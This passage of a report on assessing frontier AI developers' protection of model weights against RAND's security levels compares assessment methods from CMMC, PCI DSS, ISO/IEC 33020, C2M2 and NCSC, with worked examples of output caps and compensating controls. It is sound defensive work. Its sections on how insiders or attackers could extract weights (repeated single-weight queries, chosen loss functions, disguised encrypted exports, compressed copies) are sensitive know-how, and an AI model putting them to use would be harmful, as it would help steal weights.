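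Assessors disagreed more on some items than on others. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes* (1996), El Emam, Briand and Smith had two assessors independently rate 21 examples of 15 processes. Six of the 15 fell below the researchers' minimum for agreement, three of them because of systematic bias by either an internal or an external assessor. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) found generally high agreement, but ratings of one practice were unreliable. A trial assessment of a single developer could also show which RAND items need rewriting.

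Research on vulnerability scoring is less encouraging. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Assessors answer eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attack requires action by a user, and a formula turns the answers into a score. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) gave 196 CVSS users written descriptions of four flaws each.

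One flaw let an attacker plant a malicious script on a web page, where it would run whenever somebody visited. The official examples treat the visit as a user action, but only 58 percent of participants did. Official guidance also covered whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component's own security boundary, but participants split roughly 60 to 40 on that question for all five flaws that the researchers analyzed.

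Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of their original flaws again, and 68 percent of this group changed the severity category of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed category. If assessors of weight security varied as much, a developer's score could rise or fall between annual assessments even if its security stayed the same.

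The study probably overstates the inconsistency of CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions that experienced users had called problematic. Participants also worked from short descriptions, so they had less information than an assessor who can question engineers and inspect a system.

Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone planning an assessment is that participants with more years of CVSS use did no better at matching the official answers, but those who consulted the documentation while scoring did. The strongest predictor was knowing how the documentation covers seven specific cases. About 30 percent of participants had never read it. Personal factors together explained only about 12 percent of the variation, and Wunder and colleagues concluded that the causes probably lay more in CVSS's questions and documentation than in its users.

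None of these studies tested RAND's measures, so their figures can't predict how much assessors of weight security would disagree. But the studies do suggest that hiring experienced assessors won't be enough to prevent disagreement if the wording is loose.

### Making judgments more consistent

**Determination statements.** NIST SP 800-171A, the companion guide for assessing NIST SP 800-171, breaks each requirement into short statements that an assessor finds true or false. For idle screens, the assessor must determine that the organization has defined a period of inactivity, that the system locks after that period, and that the lock hides whatever was on the screen. An assessor can treat RAND's measures the same way. At SL3, RAND asks for premises to be "meticulously swept for unauthorized devices routinely (e.g., monthly)", which could become four statements:

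- The developer has a written list of the rooms and equipment that each sweep must cover, including every room that holds weights.
- No more than 31 days passed between sweeps at any time in the last 12 months.
- The record of each sweep shows who did it, what tools they used and what they found.
- In a trial, the sweep team found every test device that the assessor had hidden.

Only the monthly interval comes directly from RAND. The rest is the assessor's interpretation of "meticulously", and the list should label it that way so that readers can disagree.

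NIST SP 800-171A does not say how soon a screen must lock, so an organization that chose two hours could still satisfy its determination statements. For a RAND assessment, the assessor should set such values in advance, because a developer allowed to set them could choose whatever it already does. RAND's example figures, such as 60 seconds for the screen lock, are the natural defaults.

Where RAND gives no figure, assessors can use its attacker classes to help set one. The SL3 red team has to simulate OC3 attackers, who can spend up to $1 million over several months. An assessor might therefore define "substantial funding" as at least $500,000 for an exercise lasting at least three months. Another might choose $250,000, and neither figure is obviously wrong. If a developer spent $300,000, the assessor should report that the result depends on the threshold.

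One participant in the study by Wunder and colleagues admitted picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low severity score. An assessor who already has a view of a developer could similarly interpret "substantial" to fit that view, perhaps without noticing. Setting the values before seeing any evidence makes this harder.

When an item is hard to define with numbers, an assessor can write anchor examples, which are sample cases with the correct judgment for each. For "elite external team", one anchor might be a team whose members have repeatedly found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. That team would meet the requirement. Another anchor might be an accredited testing firm that mostly runs commercial scanning tools. That firm might satisfy the SL2 measure, which requires an external review by an accredited organization, but it would not satisfy the SL3 measure.

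The most valuable anchors are borderline cases, since assessors are unlikely to disagree about easy ones. A good example would be a team with an excellent record against websites but no experience of operating systems. The anchors should also appear beside the item on the assessment form. The CVSS guidance includes 29 worked examples, but it is spread over three documents, and Wunder and colleagues suspect that this discourages people from using it. They recommend building fuller guidance into the online calculator that most users rely on.

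**Double scoring.** Two assessors can judge every item independently and then resolve their differences, as in the SPICE trials. They should record their first judgments before any discussion, since kappa would otherwise measure agreement reached through negotiation. In the 40-item example, they would have eight items to resolve. If they can't agree, a third person decides and writes down the reason.

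Using two assessors needn't double the cost of an assessment, because both can attend the same interviews. If money is short, the second assessor could score only the items that contain adjectives or judgments about people. A developer could also pair one of its own staff with an outsider, but should then check whether the insider consistently scores more generously. Rejudging a sample of old evidence each year would help separate real progress from changes in the assessors' judgment.

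However, double scoring reveals a mistake only when the assessors don't both make it. Two people trained by the same firm may misread the wording in the same way and never discover it.

Each resolved dispute can be published as a precedent, with the question, answer, reason and date, so that assessors of other developers can follow it. The "Level 6" error would make a good first entry. Without a shared record, each assessment firm might become consistent in its own work but diverge from the others, which would do little to reconcile outside estimates of where developers stand.

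A new interpretation can also change a score when the developer's security hasn't changed. For example, a developer could lose an item if a ruling says that contractors don't count toward the security team. Assessors should state in the report which version of the interpretations they used and, when comparing years, rescore the earlier evidence under the new version. Published rulings should leave out details of the developer's defenses, which SL4 requires the developer to keep confidential.

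### Does precise wording encourage box-ticking?

The main objection to such precise wording is that developers will do only what it requires. A developer could schedule a sweep every 31 days but have a guard do it by walking through the building in ten minutes. It could meet the 100-person limit by giving 100 people access and having them run jobs for everyone else. RAND warned more generally that an overly prescriptive framework may redirect attention from an organization's specific needs toward a predefined list.

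But developers can also exploit vague wording. A developer that wants to spend little can argue that its red-team budget was "substantial", and the assessor has no stated threshold to cite in reply. RAND leaned toward concrete measures partly because organizations that define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need. It considered this a particular problem when a company's security affects the wider public.

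Better items can also reduce the incentive to game them. The hidden test devices would expose the ten-minute walk-through, because the developer has to find the devices as well as follow a schedule. The assessor can test honeypots in a similar way, by opening a decoy file without warning the security team and checking whether an alert arrives. Each item can also include a sentence on its purpose. If 100 people are running jobs for 500 others, the assessor can then record that the developer satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose, and refer the case for a second opinion. This brings back some judgment, but the judgment is visible and has a written reason.

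The objection is stronger at SL4 and SL5. A precise threshold there may turn one side of an unresolved expert dispute into a rule, and a capable attacker can study the published rule and work around it. An assessor can still specify which facts to collect, such as the maximum output rate or the number of people with access. For the disputed thresholds, it would be more honest to have named experts judge whether the safeguard is adequate and publish their reasons, including any dissent. Attempts to break in also deserve more weight at these levels. The SL4 benchmark already calls for people to start from the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. Any route they find is evidence of a gap, even if the developer met the requirement as worded.

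## Judging one item as met, unmet or partly met

Even when an item's wording is settled, the result depends on which verdicts the assessor is allowed to give. SL3 requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code. Suppose a developer enforces this rule in only 19 of its 20 code repositories. The item would normally fail under the US defense department's method, but 95 percent coverage could earn the top grade on an international scale for rating business processes.

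### The binary method

CMMC assessors mark each requirement MET, NOT MET or NOT APPLICABLE. Under DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), they first judge the requirement's assessment objectives, which come from NIST SP 800-171A. A single NOT MET objective fails the whole requirement. The 110 requirements have 320 objectives in total, according to *CMMC Level 2*, a guide by the software vendor Virtru. A contractor that fails 20 objectives, each in a different requirement, therefore meets 94 percent of the objectives but only 82 percent of the requirements.

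The first requirement in the catalog limits system access to authorized users, to processes acting for them and to authorized devices. Ross, Dempsey and Pillitteri (2018), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, divide it into six objectives. An assessor might find the following at an imaginary developer's research cluster:

| Objective | Evidence | Finding |
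|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified authorized users | Current list of 240 people, each with a named approver | Satisfied |
| It has identified processes that act for users | Register of automated accounts | Satisfied |
| It has identified authorized devices | Up-to-date inventory | Satisfied |
| Only authorized users can get in | A former employee's account no longer works | Satisfied |
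| Only authorized processes can get in | The cluster rejects an unregistered script | Satisfied |
| Only authorized devices can get in | An unlisted laptop connects with a valid password | Other than satisfied |

The developer fails one of the six objectives, so the requirement is NOT MET. The assessor discovered this failure only by plugging in a laptop. DoD expects most objectives to need this kind of testing, because interviews show only what staff believe. It also rejects draft policies as evidence.

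"Other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. In an assessment of weight security, it would be better to record "unmet" and "not determined" separately. Neither earns credit, but the developer needs to fix a system if an item is unmet and produce evidence if it is not determined.

The all-or-nothing rule stops good paperwork from making up for missing protection. Another requirement covers the flow of sensitive information, and Ross and colleagues give it five objectives. Four require the organization to define its policies, its methods, the permitted sources and destinations, and its authorizations. Only the fifth requires it to enforce them. A developer that documented everything but enforced nothing would meet 80 percent of the objectives without controlling where its data went.

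DoD has assessors mark some requirements as MET despite gaps. A "temporary deficiency" qualifies if the contractor has documented it and is making progress on a fix. The deficiency must have arisen after implementation or affect only a very limited subset of equipment during the roll-out, but it has no standard time limit. Documented "enduring exceptions" also count as MET. These are cases where full compliance isn't feasible, as with some test equipment.

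An assessor of weight security should not apply either exception to measures that guard the weights directly. If a debugging machine can't support the restricted interface that SL3 requires, a thief can copy the weights from it even if the developer has documented the reason.

In May 2024, NIST replaced the 2018 assessment guide with a revision of the same title (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), but CMMC still relies on the 2018 edition. An assessor who uses these objectives should say which edition they come from.

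### Scales with more than two grades

The international standard ISO/IEC 33020 (ISO/IEC, 2019) defines a four-step scale that assessors use to rate process attributes, such as how well an organization manages the process. The standard descends from the draft that the SPICE trials tested.

| Rating | Share achieved | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0 to 15% | Little or none |
| Partially achieved | Over 15% to 50% | Some achievement, unpredictable in places |
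| Largely achieved | Over 50% to 85% | A systematic approach with some weaknesses |
| Fully achieved | Over 85% to 100% | A complete and systematic approach with no significant weaknesses |

To reach a given capability level, a process must be rated at least "largely achieved" on that level's attributes and "fully achieved" on the attributes of every lower level.

The assessor still has to decide what the percentages are percentages of. If the assessor counts the share of systems covered, the developer with two-person approval in 19 of 20 repositories gets "fully achieved", the same rating as a developer with no gap. The scale suits its original purpose of measuring how consistently a process meets business goals. A process that works 90 times out of 100 may be good enough for a business, but a thief needs only one of the ten failures to steal the weights.

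The US Department of Energy publishes the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), which energy companies use to evaluate themselves. An organization marks each practice as fully, largely, partially or not implemented. "Largely" means the practice is complete but has a recognized opportunity for improvement, while "partially" means it is incomplete. *C2M2*, an introduction by the consultancy ICF, also lists "not applicable" as an option.

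According to Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model*, both "fully" and "largely" count as performing the practice. To earn a maturity level in one of the model's ten domains, an organization must perform every practice at that level and below. C2M2 therefore reduces its four possible answers to two when it awards a level. The developer with the uncovered repository would want to answer "largely", but "partially" fits better because the practice is incomplete if a repository lacks the rule.

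The *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has 41 outcomes, each with a table of indicators. An organization normally needs every indicator in the "achieved" column to earn that grade, and a single indicator in the "not achieved" column is normally enough to fail the outcome.

Only some outcomes have a middle column for "partially achieved". The outcome on managing risk has one, for example, but the outcome on board-level direction of security does not. To partially achieve the risk outcome, an organization must base its risk assessments on known and well-understood threats. To achieve it fully, the organization also needs a detailed understanding of how an attacker's actions could harm its essential functions. The middle grade is thus a lower standard with its own conditions, and NCSC warns that it should mean more than "giving credit for doing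 something vaguely relevant".

NCSC's model is the best of the three for RAND's benchmarks, because someone has to decide for each outcome whether a middle grade makes sense. The assessor has a harder job, though, since NCSC treats the indicators as aids to expert judgment and not as an inflexible checklist.

### What "partly" can mean

Three developers could each say that they have partly implemented two-person approval and mean different things. The first enforces it in 19 of 20 repositories. The second enforces it in all 20, but lets the second approver approve changes from a summary without seeing the code. The third has enforced it properly in every repository, but only since last Monday.

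The first developer has incomplete coverage, so the assessor needs a list of what the rule leaves out. The second works to a lower standard, so the assessor has to compare its practice with the wording of the item. A lower standard sometimes satisfies the same measure at a lower security level. For example, a developer that takes ten days to install critical security updates on its production systems misses the SL3 deadline of seven days but meets the SL2 deadline of 21.

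The third developer's safeguard is new and unproven. RAND recommends having "mature and effective versions" of one level's controls before investing in the next, which suggests that a safeguard's age should matter, though how much depends on the item. An assessor can test a technical block immediately by trying to get around it, and one that survives a serious attempt can count as met after a week. Repeated activities take longer to judge. If a developer began six-monthly staff screening two months ago, nobody can yet know whether the second round will happen.

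A safeguard can fall short in more than one of these ways, so the assessor should record coverage, standard and time in operation separately. Combining these into one percentage would make the developers look alike, even though the first has to fix a repository and the third may only need to wait.

### When 95 percent coverage is worth nothing

RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval of security-relevant code, and names three ways someone might: a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files, and an existing vulnerability. Someone could also bypass approval by using a repository that doesn't require it.

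Suppose an insider wants to add code that sends the weights out of the company. An insider who picked a repository at random would run into the approval rule 95 percent of the time. One who knew which repository lacked the rule would never run into it. More generally, if *c* is the share of repositories covered and *q* is the probability that the attacker can find and use the gap, then

chance that the attacker faces the rule = *c* × (1 − *q*)

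This assumes that an attacker who doesn't find the gap chooses at random and tries once. With 95 percent coverage, the chance is 95 percent when *q* is 0, 47.5 percent when *q* is 0.5, and 9.5 percent when *q* is 0.9. When *q* is 0.9, raising coverage from 95 to 99 percent improves the chance only from 9.5 to 9.9 percent, so the developer gets most of the benefit from closing the last gap.

For SL3, it is safer to assume that *q* is close to 1. RAND advises assuming that attackers at this level have unexpected access or capabilities, perhaps because they are insiders or have spent more time studying the system than its developers have.

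The calculation applies only if someone could reach the weights through the uncovered repository. If nothing in the repository can affect the weights or the systems that protect them, it doesn't contain sensitive code, and the developer has covered everything the item requires. The assessor should therefore find out what someone could do from the uncovered repository before judging the item.

Percentages taken from logs can mislead. If 950 of the last 1,000 code changes had two approvals and the other 50 went through an emergency override, the log shows how often honest employees follow the rule, but a thief can use the override every time.

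Staff training is different. Suppose a developer has trained 950 of its 1,000 employees to recognize and report phishing, and an attacker sends fake emails to 20 of them without knowing who has had the training. Assume that a trained employee has a 10 percent chance of reporting the email and an untrained one has a 1 percent chance. The chance that the security team gets at least one report is:

- 18 percent if the developer has trained nobody
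- 87 percent if it has trained 950 employees
- 88 percent if it has trained all 1,000.

In this example, 95 percent coverage keeps about 98 percent of the benefit. The reporting rates are invented, but there is some evidence that colleagues notice trouble. According to a US defense department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. That doesn't prove that training makes people report what they notice.

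Training still helps when some employees have missed it, because an attacker can't easily tell who they are and because compromising one of them doesn't usually give direct access to the weights. Both reasons may fail if the 50 untrained employees include the people who can copy the weights. An attacker could identify those people from their job titles and write only to them.

### Which SL3 measures can take a grade

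These examples suggest that an item needs a binary verdict if an attacker who found the gap could use it to reach the weights or to disable something that protects them. An item can be scored as partly met if attackers can't readily find or choose the gap and the part already in place reduces the risk by itself. In doubtful cases the binary verdict is safer, because too much credit can hide a route to the weights, while too little mostly means the developer gets less recognition than it deserves.

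| SL3 measure or item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted software interface | Binary | One unrestricted interface to one copy is enough for a theft |
| Guarded or locked data centers | Binary | An intruder will use whichever route lacks the two required barriers |
| Two-person approval of sensitive code | Binary | An insider can make the change wherever the rule is missing |
| Two independent security layers | Binary | RAND treats the failure of either layer as a failure of the system's security |
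| Background checks and screening | Binary for people with access to weights or sensitive systems, graded for other staff | One unscreened person with access may be the thief |
| Manual monitoring of sensitive interactions | Graded | RAND asks only for a sample, and a thief can't be sure what it will include |
| Honeypots | Graded | Intruders don't know which systems are decoys |
| Security training | Graded, if everyone with access to the weights has had it | Attackers can't easily tell who has missed it |

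RAND's SL3 measure on software updates sets example deadlines and disallows access when an update is late. These two parts should be judged separately. The access rule should be judged as either met or unmet, while updating on time can be partly met. If late devices lose access, a developer that updates 95 percent of its devices on time has a fairly minor problem, because the other 5 percent can't reach anything sensitive. If late devices keep their access, an attacker can look for the unpatched ones.

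Ceilings on access are best judged as either met or unmet, with the headcount reported beside the verdict. The rule would permit a verdict of partly met, because a developer that lets 101 people run their own code on the weights is barely riskier than one that lets 100. But RAND set the limit at 100, and an assessor who softened it would bring back the disagreement that a fixed number avoids. The headcount still lets readers distinguish 101 people from 400.

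The assessor should set the conditions for "partly met" in advance. For a training requirement, "partly met" might require that 80 percent of staff, including everyone with access to the weights, have completed the course in the past year, and "met" might require 98 percent. Neither figure comes from RAND.

### The case for grades and the case for binary verdicts

Grades show progress that a binary rule doesn't record. If a developer raises the share of trained staff from 30 to 75 percent in a year, a binary rule with a 98 percent threshold marks the item unmet both before and after. DOE recommends maturity models partly so that organizations can evaluate their current capability and set goals for improvement. Grades also let an outsider distinguish a developer that has nearly finished from one that hasn't started.

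That distinction matters less when deciding what still needs work. C2M2's own reports summarize partially implemented and not implemented practices together, as the contents of DOE's *C2M2 V2.1 PDF-Based Self-Evaluation Tool User Guide* show.

Binary verdicts leave fewer boundaries to argue over. A four-step scale has three boundaries for each item, so grading all 40 SL3 measures this way would create 120 places for dispute, compared with 40 under a binary rule. Each dispute would affect the result less, but the developer's staff know their systems better than the assessor does and could press for the higher grade every time. Assessors in the SPICE trials agreed fairly well on a four-point scale, so grades needn't be arbitrary, but those assessments didn't decide whether a company could sell a product or win a contract.

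CMMC assessments affect contracts, and the program's federal rule, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, credits partial implementation "only in limited cases", such as multifactor authentication. C2M2 is mainly a tool for self-improvement and lets organizations choose from four answers. The contrast fits the idea that binary verdicts work better when money is at stake, but it's weak evidence because different departments designed the schemes for different industries.

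Under a binary rule, a contractor can't argue for "largely met" but can still argue that the requirement doesn't apply or that the problem is only a temporary deficiency. The assessor then needs firm rules for exceptions rather than for grades.

The UK reduces bargaining by setting the target before the assessment. NCSC lets oversight bodies write profiles that specify which outcomes an organization must achieve fully and which only partially. The NHS, for example, expects only "Partially Achieved" for an organization's incident response plan. Under GovAssure, the scheme for critical government systems, independent reviewers check a department's self-assessment against a set profile, as the sample in the UK Government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) shows.

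Assessors of weight security can copy the practice of setting targets in advance, but they shouldn't count "partly met" as a pass. RAND describes each benchmark as the estimated minimum for its level, so passing a developer on partial measures would lower the standard for that level.

An assessor can also keep the binary verdict and still show progress. Ross and colleagues allow organizations to divide failed findings into subcategories by severity, which adds detail but gives no partial credit. The record for two-person approval might then read: "Unmet. Enforced in 19 of 20 repositories, up from 12 last year. The remaining repository contains code for the weight interface." This recognizes the seven repositories the developer fixed and shows anyone relying on the assessment that an insider can still bypass the rule.

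## When an alternative safeguard counts as meeting an item

A developer that lacks the safeguard an item names may have a different one that it believes works just as well, which assessors call a compensating control. RAND allows for developers "achieving similar goals in a slightly different way", and its entries on NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC accept "an equivalent alternative" to measures that overlap with an earlier level. It would be odd to allow equivalents only for those measures, but RAND doesn't explain how to judge whether an alternative is equivalent.

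### Three designs for the same measure

The best guide is the SL3 measure on interfaces to the weights. RAND offers three designs for it, all meant to keep even authorized researchers from copying them.

In the first, people reach the weights only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, trusted researchers get two functions. One runs data forward through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other takes gradients, the correction signals used in training, and passes them back through the model. The security review has to be demanding because a function that returns one weight looks harmless, but a thief can call it again for every other weight. RAND also warns against letting an engineer choose any loss function (the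 formula that measures a model's errors), because the engineer could use the results to extract the weights.

The second design lets authorized people run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave. A server might have one connection that only accepts input and another that releases no more than 400KB an hour.

The third puts the weights on an isolated network. Engineers work freely on machines with disabled ports and no outside connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. This relies on people being unable to take much data out in their heads or on paper. RAND warns that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

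These designs use mostly different technology, but each limits how much of the weights an authorized person can take. An assessor can judge a fourth design by whether it does the same. Suppose a developer lets researchers run any code and export as much as they like, provided a colleague looks through each file first. A thief could encrypt stolen weights and label them as experimental data, and the colleague would probably not notice. The design doesn't reliably limit what leaves, so it isn't equivalent.

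RAND lets the security team reject any of the three designs or add others. That is reasonable advice for a security team, but if an assessor accepted whatever the developer's own team approved, the developer would be assessing itself.

Changing the design can also affect other items. A developer that moves 80 researchers from the second design to the third still meets the interface item but now exceeds the 50-person limit for direct access on an isolated network.

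### Checking an output cap

Whether the second design is strong enough depends on the numbers. RAND's example limit is 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and its sample server would release:

400KB × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 3.5GB a year

For a model of one terabyte (1,000GB), that is 0.35 percent, comfortably within the limit.

However, a useful copy may be much smaller than the full weights, and RAND advises assuming at least a tenfold reduction. If a thief needs only a quarter of the weights and takes four bits of each 16-bit weight, the copy is one-sixteenth of the original size.

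| Assumed size of a useful copy | Share released per year at 400KB an hour |
|---|---|
| 1,000GB (no reduction) | 0.35% |
| 100GB (tenfold reduction) | 3.5% |
| 62.5GB (sixteenfold reduction) | 5.6% |

With the tenfold reduction, the sample server is at 3.5 times the 1 percent limit. To comply, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 114KB an hour. A cap of 400KB an hour would comply only if the model were at least 3.5 terabytes.

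RAND also writes that researchers under this arrangement can read no more than about 100 bits per second, but 400KB an hour is about 890 bits per second. At 100 bits per second, the server would release 0.39GB a year, or about 0.4 percent of a 100GB copy, and would pass. The assessor should therefore base the calculation on the measured output rate.

Exceeding the limit doesn't mean that a theft is close. At 3.5GB a year, a thief would need more than 28 years to take 100GB. But ten such servers, each with its own cap of 400KB an hour, could release 100GB in less than three years, so the assessor has to add up the output of all of a developer's servers.

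The result also depends on the model's size. If the developer switches to an equally capable model of 200GB, the same cap allows 17.5 percent of a useful copy to leave each year. RAND accepts that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. An assessor who approves a cap should record the model's size and reassess the cap when that size changes.

A safeguard approved at SL3 doesn't automatically meet the SL4 item either. The example limit at SL4 is looser, at 5 percent, but hardware has to enforce it and it covers every continuous connection out of the protected area. A software cap fails the SL4 item even if the output is far below 5 percent.

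### Rules from card payments and defense contracting

Companies that handle payment card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. It allows a compensating control when a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents a company from meeting a requirement as written. The company fills in a worksheet with six entries:

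1. the constraint
2. the substitute and how it addresses the original's purpose
3. the original's objective and the objective that the substitute meets
4. any added risk from not having the original
5. how the company validated and tested the substitute
6. how the company will maintain it.

The substitute must provide a similar level of defense and go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. The PCI Security Standards Council gives the example of a company that doesn't encrypt administrators' passwords when sending them over a network. The company can't offer complex passwords or lockouts as a substitute, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit and the standard already requires both.

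A company can count a safeguard as a substitute if the standard requires it only in some other area. It can also combine existing safeguards with new ones. For instance, if a vendor hasn't yet released a security update, the company could separate the vulnerable system from the rest of its network, restrict which devices can reach it and monitor all traffic to it. But a company can't use a substitute to excuse a task it failed to do six months ago. The assessor must re-evaluate every substitute each year.

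PCI DSS has a separate "customized approach" for companies that choose to meet a requirement's objective in their own way. The company analyzes the risk and tests its design, and then the assessor devises and runs further tests. An assessor who helped design the safeguard can't assess it. Some requirements are not eligible, and companies that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use this approach. It suits only organizations with robust risk management and the capacity to design, test and maintain their own safeguards, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's June 2026 announcement, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*.

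The US defense department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, is more lenient in one respect and stricter in another. It is more lenient because it allows an "enduring exception" when full compliance isn't feasible. The assessor scores the requirement as MET if the contractor describes the exception, "along with any mitigations", in its system security plan, the document that explains how it protects its systems. Unlike a temporary deficiency, an enduring exception doesn't require a plan for a fix.

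The rule sets no minimum for the mitigations. As written, it appears to give a contractor full credit for an enduring exception even with no mitigations in place. The text on CMMC's Level 3 is more helpful because it allows a real substitute, an intermediary device that supplies protection a specialized machine can't provide for itself.

Under the stricter route, the department's chief information officer must rule that an alternative is equally effective. The contractor includes the ruling in its security plan, and the assessor scores the requirement as MET if the environment hasn't changed since.

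| Route | Reason needed | Protection required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS compensating control | Technical or business constraint | Similar level of defense | Assessor |
| PCI DSS customized approach | None, if the requirement is eligible | Meets the stated objective | Assessor who had no part in the design |
| CMMC enduring exception | Full compliance not feasible | No stated minimum | Assessor, from the security plan |
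| CMMC approved alternative | Not stated in the scoring rule | Equally effective | Department's chief information officer |

Every route except the enduring exception requires someone to compare the substitute with the original.

### A test for weight security

RAND built its levels around attack vectors and classes of attacker, so a substitute should match the original on both. PCI DSS contributes the ideas that a substitute must add something and that someone must test it. An assessor could therefore accept a substitute if it meets four conditions:

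1. **It blocks the same attack vector.** If the original blocks several, the substitute has to block them all.
2. **It works against the same class of attacker.** For an SL3 item, that means both a well-funded criminal group and an insider with significant access.
3. **It is independent of safeguards already counted.** The list must not already require it, and it should not fail whenever one of the others does.
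4. **It has passed a test.** People who had no part in designing it have tried to carry out the attack and failed.

The third condition resembles the way RAND treats security layers. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the rest, and reviewers test each one separately. If a developer's three substitutes all rely on the same login system, each may look adequate on its own, but an attacker who takes over that system defeats all three.

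To apply the first condition, the assessor has to know the purpose of the original item. PCI DSS states an objective for most of its requirements, but many of RAND's entries give none. The assessor should therefore write a sentence on each item's purpose before the developer proposes substitutes. Otherwise, the developer could describe the purpose in a way that suits its own safeguard.

Some items don't correspond to any particular attack. For example, at SL3, at least one member of the security team must have hands-on experience with attackers as skilled as a capable state. Nobody can test a substitute for that experience by attempting a break-in, so it is simplest not to allow substitutes for this item.

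The four conditions don't require the developer to have a constraint that justifies the substitute, as PCI DSS does for a compensating control; recording the reason for the substitute is enough. A substitute protects the weights equally well whether the developer needed it or preferred it, and RAND doesn't require a reason. Requiring a constraint would leave assessors with fewer substitutes to judge, but it would also penalize developers for choosing a better design.

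### One substitute that passes and one that fails

Suppose a developer is two months into a training run when a vendor releases a critical security update for a remote management service on the cluster's servers. Installing the update would require restarting the servers, and the developer wants to wait three weeks for a planned pause. SL3's example deadline for production systems is seven days, and the assessor applies it to the cluster. The measure also requires denying access to systems that miss the deadline, which would halt the run. The developer instead switches off the service on every server and blocks its network traffic.

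A second developer keeps weights in a rented data hall behind a single locked door. SL3 requires at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines. The landlord won't allow another door, so the developer doubles its spending on network monitoring.

| Condition | Switching off the service | More network monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack vector | Yes: attackers can't exploit a flaw in a service that isn't running | No: an intruder can remove a drive without creating network traffic |
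| Same class of attacker | Yes: only administrators can restart the service, and they already control the servers | No: criminals and insiders could both get through one door |
| Independent | Yes: the developer normally needs the service, so no other item required it to be off | No: SL3 already requires automated detection of unusual activity |
| Tested | An outside team runs the known attack from inside the network and fails on every server | A tester enters the hall and removes a drive without triggering a network alert |
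| **Result** | **Met by substitute until the service restarts** | **Unmet** |

The first substitute works only because the developer can do without the service for three weeks. If the flaw were in the software that operates the AI chips, switching that software off would stop the training run. The developer could watch for signs of an attack instead, but an alert might come after the attacker had reached the weights, so the item would be unmet until the developer installed the update.

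The second developer fails the item, despite its real constraint and even if its monitoring is excellent, because, as RAND notes, extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Technical defenses against physical attacks can still count, such as the tamper-resistant modules in RAND's SL5 benchmark. A locked cage around the servers in the data hall would probably be enough, although it is arguably a second locked entryway and so meets the item as written.

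### How much flexibility to allow

AI developers have good reasons to want flexibility, since their training runs can last for months and some of their research requires close access to the weights. RAND acknowledges that security recommendations must fit the circumstances and constraints of each system. It also expects its advice on AI-specific defenses to change rapidly and considers those measures less reliable than most of the others. At SL2, for example, it calls for adding secret text before each user's prompt to limit an attacker's control over the output. If researchers find a better defense, an assessor who still insisted on the secret text would reward the developer that kept the older method.

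The danger is that a developer could argue its way to a level. It knows its systems better than the assessor does, decides which substitutes to propose and benefits from each one that the assessor accepts. Suppose it meets 30 of the 40 SL3 measures as written and offers substitutes for the other ten. If the assessor accepts them all, its score rises from 75 to 100 percent. If each decision has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

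1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

If we assume, for illustration, that each substitute has an independent 10 percent chance of being judged wrongly, the chance of at least one error among three substitutes would be 27 percent. The risk grows with the number of substitutes at any error rate above zero.

The card industry's experience doesn't establish how often companies abuse alternative safeguards. In its 2026 announcement, the PCI Security Standards Council described both of its options as "often misunderstood", which is evidence of confusion but not of abuse. It also warned that incomplete documentation can leave an assessor unable to confirm that a safeguard is working. The rules against counting a safeguard twice or excusing a missed task after the fact address obvious ways to exploit the system, but they aren't evidence of how many companies have tried.

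Allowing substitutes under strict conditions seems better than banning them, since a ban would sometimes force a developer to replace a good safeguard with a worse one. The assessor should mark these items "met by substitute" and report how many there are. In the example above, the assessor would report "30 measures met as written and ten by substitute" instead of "40 out of 40", so that a reader who distrusts substitutes can work out the stricter score.

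When a developer assesses itself, it should list its substitute safeguards but score the items they replace as unmet until someone independent has tested the substitutes. This is stricter than the payment card industry's rule for compensating controls, which lets a company count them in a self-assessment. The extra caution is reasonable because stolen weights can't be taken back or replaced the way a stolen card number can.

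Assessors should accept fewer substitutes at SL4 and SL5. Testers can rarely match a state agency, so their failure to defeat a safeguard is weaker evidence that the agency would fail too. RAND's experts also disagreed about what would stop such attackers, so it is hard to establish how much protection the original measure provides, let alone whether a substitute provides the same. Assessors should require the measure as written unless the substitute is clearly stronger.

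## Letting the weakest result set the level

Once every item has a verdict, the assessor has to turn the list into a level. The strictest way is the weakest-link rule: a developer's level is the highest one at which it meets every item, including every item from the levels below. If *G* is the lowest level at which the developer has a gap, then

developer's level = *G* − 1

A developer with a gap at SL1 has no level, and one with no gaps is at SL5. An approved substitute counts as meeting the item, an item that doesn't apply is excluded from scoring, and "partly met" counts as unmet.

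Here is the rule applied to four imaginary developers, counting by RAND's measures:

| Developer | SL1 (26 measures) | SL2 (40) | SL3 (40) | SL4 (41) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
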